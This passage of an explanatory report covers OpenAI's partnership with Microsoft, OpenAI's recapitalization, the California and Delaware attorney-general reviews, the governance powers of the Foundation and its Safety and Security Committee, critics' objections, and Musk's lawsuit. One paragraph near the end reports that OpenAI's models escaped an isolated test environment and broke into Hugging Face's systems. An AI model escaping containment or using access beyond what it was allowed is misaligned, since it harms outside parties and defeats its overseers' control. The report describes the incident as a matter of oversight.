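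OpenAI also accounted for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June, according to a Bloomberg estimate reported by The Next Web. The figure is rough because Microsoft did not publish its AI revenue for the year. Bloomberg estimated that revenue at about $34 billion by assuming that the business had kept growing at the 123 percent annual rate Microsoft reported for the March quarter.

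Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for future sales. At the end of March 2026, it had $627 billion of contracted business revenue that it had not yet recorded, 99 percent more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the increase was 26 percent. These figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $230 billion of the total. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose expected revenue and be left with data centres it had built to serve that demand. Its stake in OpenAI would presumably lose value too. The writer Ed Zitron similarly argues that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's computing bill presented as growth.

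### Who conceded more

In October 2025, Nolan judged that Microsoft had extracted significant concessions. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that giving up cloud exclusivity was a "major concession" by Microsoft, but that Microsoft got more in return. Kerravala thought Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing power anyway, and had traded exclusivity for long-term access to OpenAI's technology. Investors seemed to agree, as Microsoft's stock rose 2 percent.

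After the April amendment, Windows Central emphasized what Microsoft had lost, describing a partnership that had become steadily less exclusive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reported at least three revisions since the start of 2025. The companies presented the amendment as a simplification that gave both more certainty.

Kerravala's reading of the October terms is persuasive, because Microsoft gave up a right it could not fully use and gained two more years of access to OpenAI's models. The April revision is harder to judge. The exclusivity Microsoft gave up was worth less than it appeared, since OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, as Foley points out, and a verified AGI declaration could have ended that exclusivity. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it benefits indirectly when OpenAI sells more through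 a competitor's cloud, and it collects its revenue share on those sales until OpenAI reaches the cap.

The cap is the main uncertainty. If the panel would have verified AGI well before 2030, the amendment probably preserved years of payments to Microsoft. If not, Microsoft accepted a limit on money it would have received anyway. If Nadella still regarded talk of imminent AGI as hype in April 2026, he would have seen little value in protection against an early AGI declaration. Ending Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI and the dispute over Amazon would then have been more attractive.

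## The reviews by the California and Delaware attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the recapitalization because they are responsible for protecting charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. Microsoft also had a say because it held a contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California had authority because OpenAI had a presence there. State law gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or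 hold assets in California. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) cites this law as the basis for the review.

Neither office formally approved the recapitalization. Each could have gone to court to stop it, and each agreed, on conditions, not to object.

### How the reviews changed the plan

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Her office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. The office wanted the safety mission to come before profit, and it wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. It coordinated with Bonta's office.

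On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Such a transfer had a precedent. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* recounts.

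OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, rejected the comparison to health care cases. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the nonprofit was not converting into anything, and that those cases relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI. They wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit arm, which it had received at an independently determined fair value in 2019 and had never diverted to private use. They added that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure.

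Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued that OpenAI did not need to restructure, because capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment hardly limits fundraising. Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, quotes this argument with approval. But only the first investors had a cap that high. Later investors had lower caps and so had more reason to care about them.

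OpenAI's May letter also helps show when the states obtained their concessions. By then OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could veto a sale or a change of mission. But the directors would have had to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affected. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes former OpenAI employees, objected to this in a letter that month, pointing out that directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, imposed one. The final certificate imposes such a duty on matters of safety and security.

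In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said their offices would enforce safe deployment. OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. California's memorandum is dated 27 October, and Delaware announced its Statement of No Objection the next day.

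### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation's control rests on its Class N shares, a special class that carries the power to appoint the PBC's directors. While it holds them, the PBC needs its written approval for several major steps. California also gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to some of these:

| Step | Foundation's written approval | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
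| Changing the PBC's mission | Required | Required |
| Selling the company or its material assets | Required | Required if control changes |
| Reducing the rights of the Class N shares | Required if the change hits them disproportionately | Required if the reduction is material |
| Issuing more Class N shares, or other shares that vote on directors | Required, with exceptions for Class B shares | Only if it falls under another heading |
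| Amending the PBC's governance guidelines | Required | Not required |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Implied | Required |

Bonta may hire experts to examine these transactions at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to act, but he cannot veto a transaction and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that this rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

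The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains part of the Foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution describing the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which actions count as "safety and security". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the PBC's meetings as an observer.

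The PBC must also give the Foundation the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

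### The second Foundation-only director

When the recapitalization closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board. OpenAI had committed to adding a second such director within a year. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, but to both boards, and Not For Private Gain (2026) still listed the commitment as unfulfilled in its September update.

By 9 September the OpenAI Foundation had announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC and be a non-voting observer at the PBC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human interests.

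This meets Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's version is less clear because it requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the Foundation) besides the chair, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" refers to the signing date, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which supports that reading. Still, the appointment serves the apparent purpose at least as well, since a newcomer has never owed a duty to the PBC's shareholders.

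### What this means for Microsoft

Microsoft's shares do not appoint a single director. Nor could Microsoft buy OpenAI without the Foundation's approval.

California's memorandum and Delaware's press release use the word "sole" only for the Foundation's power to appoint directors, while Transformer and Obsolete describe its power to remove them as exclusive too. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

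The ownership figures at closing roughly indicate how much influence that vote gives Microsoft. The Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft 27 percent and all other shareholders 47 percent. If every share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes takes about 67 percent of all votes, and shareholders other than the Foundation hold 74 percent. The other shareholders cannot reach 67 percent without Microsoft, and Microsoft needs about 85 percent of their votes. Microsoft can therefore block such a removal much more easily than it can bring one about, as long as it and the Foundation together own more than a third of the votes. The true voting percentages differ somewhat because the published ones include employee awards that may not vote yet. If a director were removed, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

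Microsoft had little formal power over the old board either. The April petition alleged that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Microsoft had no seats on the nonprofit's board and had given up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024, after less than a year. Their reply is fair on corporate control, but it omits Microsoft's contractual say in "major decisions", which Nadella later described in court.

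Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's press release mentions Microsoft. The conditions bind OpenAI, while the contract between the two companies still governs Microsoft's licences and revenue share. The conditions can still cost Microsoft money, because a model earns nothing while the Safety and Security Committee delays it, and the directors are not allowed to consider that loss when they decide a safety question.

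Not For Private Gain regretted that the states did not fully restore the nonprofit's option to keep AGI from being commercialized. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the campaign understood Microsoft's earlier rights to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialize it at all. That option now exists only as far as the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Foundation's power over directors allow.

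### The critics' objections

Most critics objected first to the overlapping boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The same people must oversee the PBC for the public and run it partly for its shareholders. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". The states responded with annual training on the directors' separate duties and a PBC board with a majority of independent members.

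The independence requirement is weaker than it looks, because the PBC's board decides which outside interests compromise a director's judgment. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Training may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but a director who serves on both boards still has duties to both organizations. Christiano's appointment therefore matters more than the training, although most Foundation directors serve on both boards.

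The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 provided some evidence that it had. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not say how long the delays lasted or what caused them, so it is hard to judge how much they cost the business.

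In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. The remit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) covers development as well as release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of these warnings. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation.

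Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The SSC has used its power over releases, so on this evidence "illusory" is too strong a word for that power. The word may be more accurate for everyday oversight, which a committee of part-time directors can hardly provide alone.

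The dispute over money is partly about control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the states to reject even a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and plausibly above $500 billion. Adding the lower figure to the $130 billion the nonprofit received implies that it deserved about three-quarters of the company. The higher figure equals OpenAI's entire valuation at the time, so it makes sense only if the company was worth far more than investors were paying. According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz thought control alone justified a stake of 20 to 40 percent.

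OpenAI's lawyers had argued in May that a valuation based on a change of control was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. Their argument covers the value of control, but not the profits above the caps, which the nonprofit did give up. They also stressed that the nonprofit would have money to spend sooner, but it has made modest use of this advantage so far. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is less than 1 percent of its stake, which Not For Private Gain valued at roughly $200 billion.

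Neither state has published figures that would settle the argument. California's memorandum lists, among the things Bonta relied on, a statement that the recapitalization is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, but his office published no valuation with it. In Delaware, Jennings had Moelis analyze the transaction, but the press release gives neither the bank's valuation nor its conclusion.

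Enforcement was the remaining worry. According to the blogger jeanne-s, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of a Delaware PBC, or $2 million worth of its shares, can sue it for neglecting its public benefit. Microsoft qualifies, but it would be suing to put the mission ahead of its own investment. The attorneys general can partly make up for this. They can act against Foundation directors who neglect their duties, and California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

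The attorneys general can enforce some of OpenAI's commitments better than others. The PBC adopted OpenAI's Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's authors, still credited the states with major concessions in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The states did win major concessions relative to the December 2024 plan, but the nonprofit lost the direct control over most of the business that it had under the capped-profit structure.

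### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case was the remaining legal threat to the recapitalization. In March 2025 a federal judge had declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in April Bonta's office had refused Musk permission to sue on California's behalf. At trial, Musk sought to dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion.

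Musk accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI's alleged breach of a charitable trust. The advisory jury did not decide that question because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Microsoft therefore kept its stake without a ruling on whether OpenAI had breached a trust or Microsoft had helped it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.
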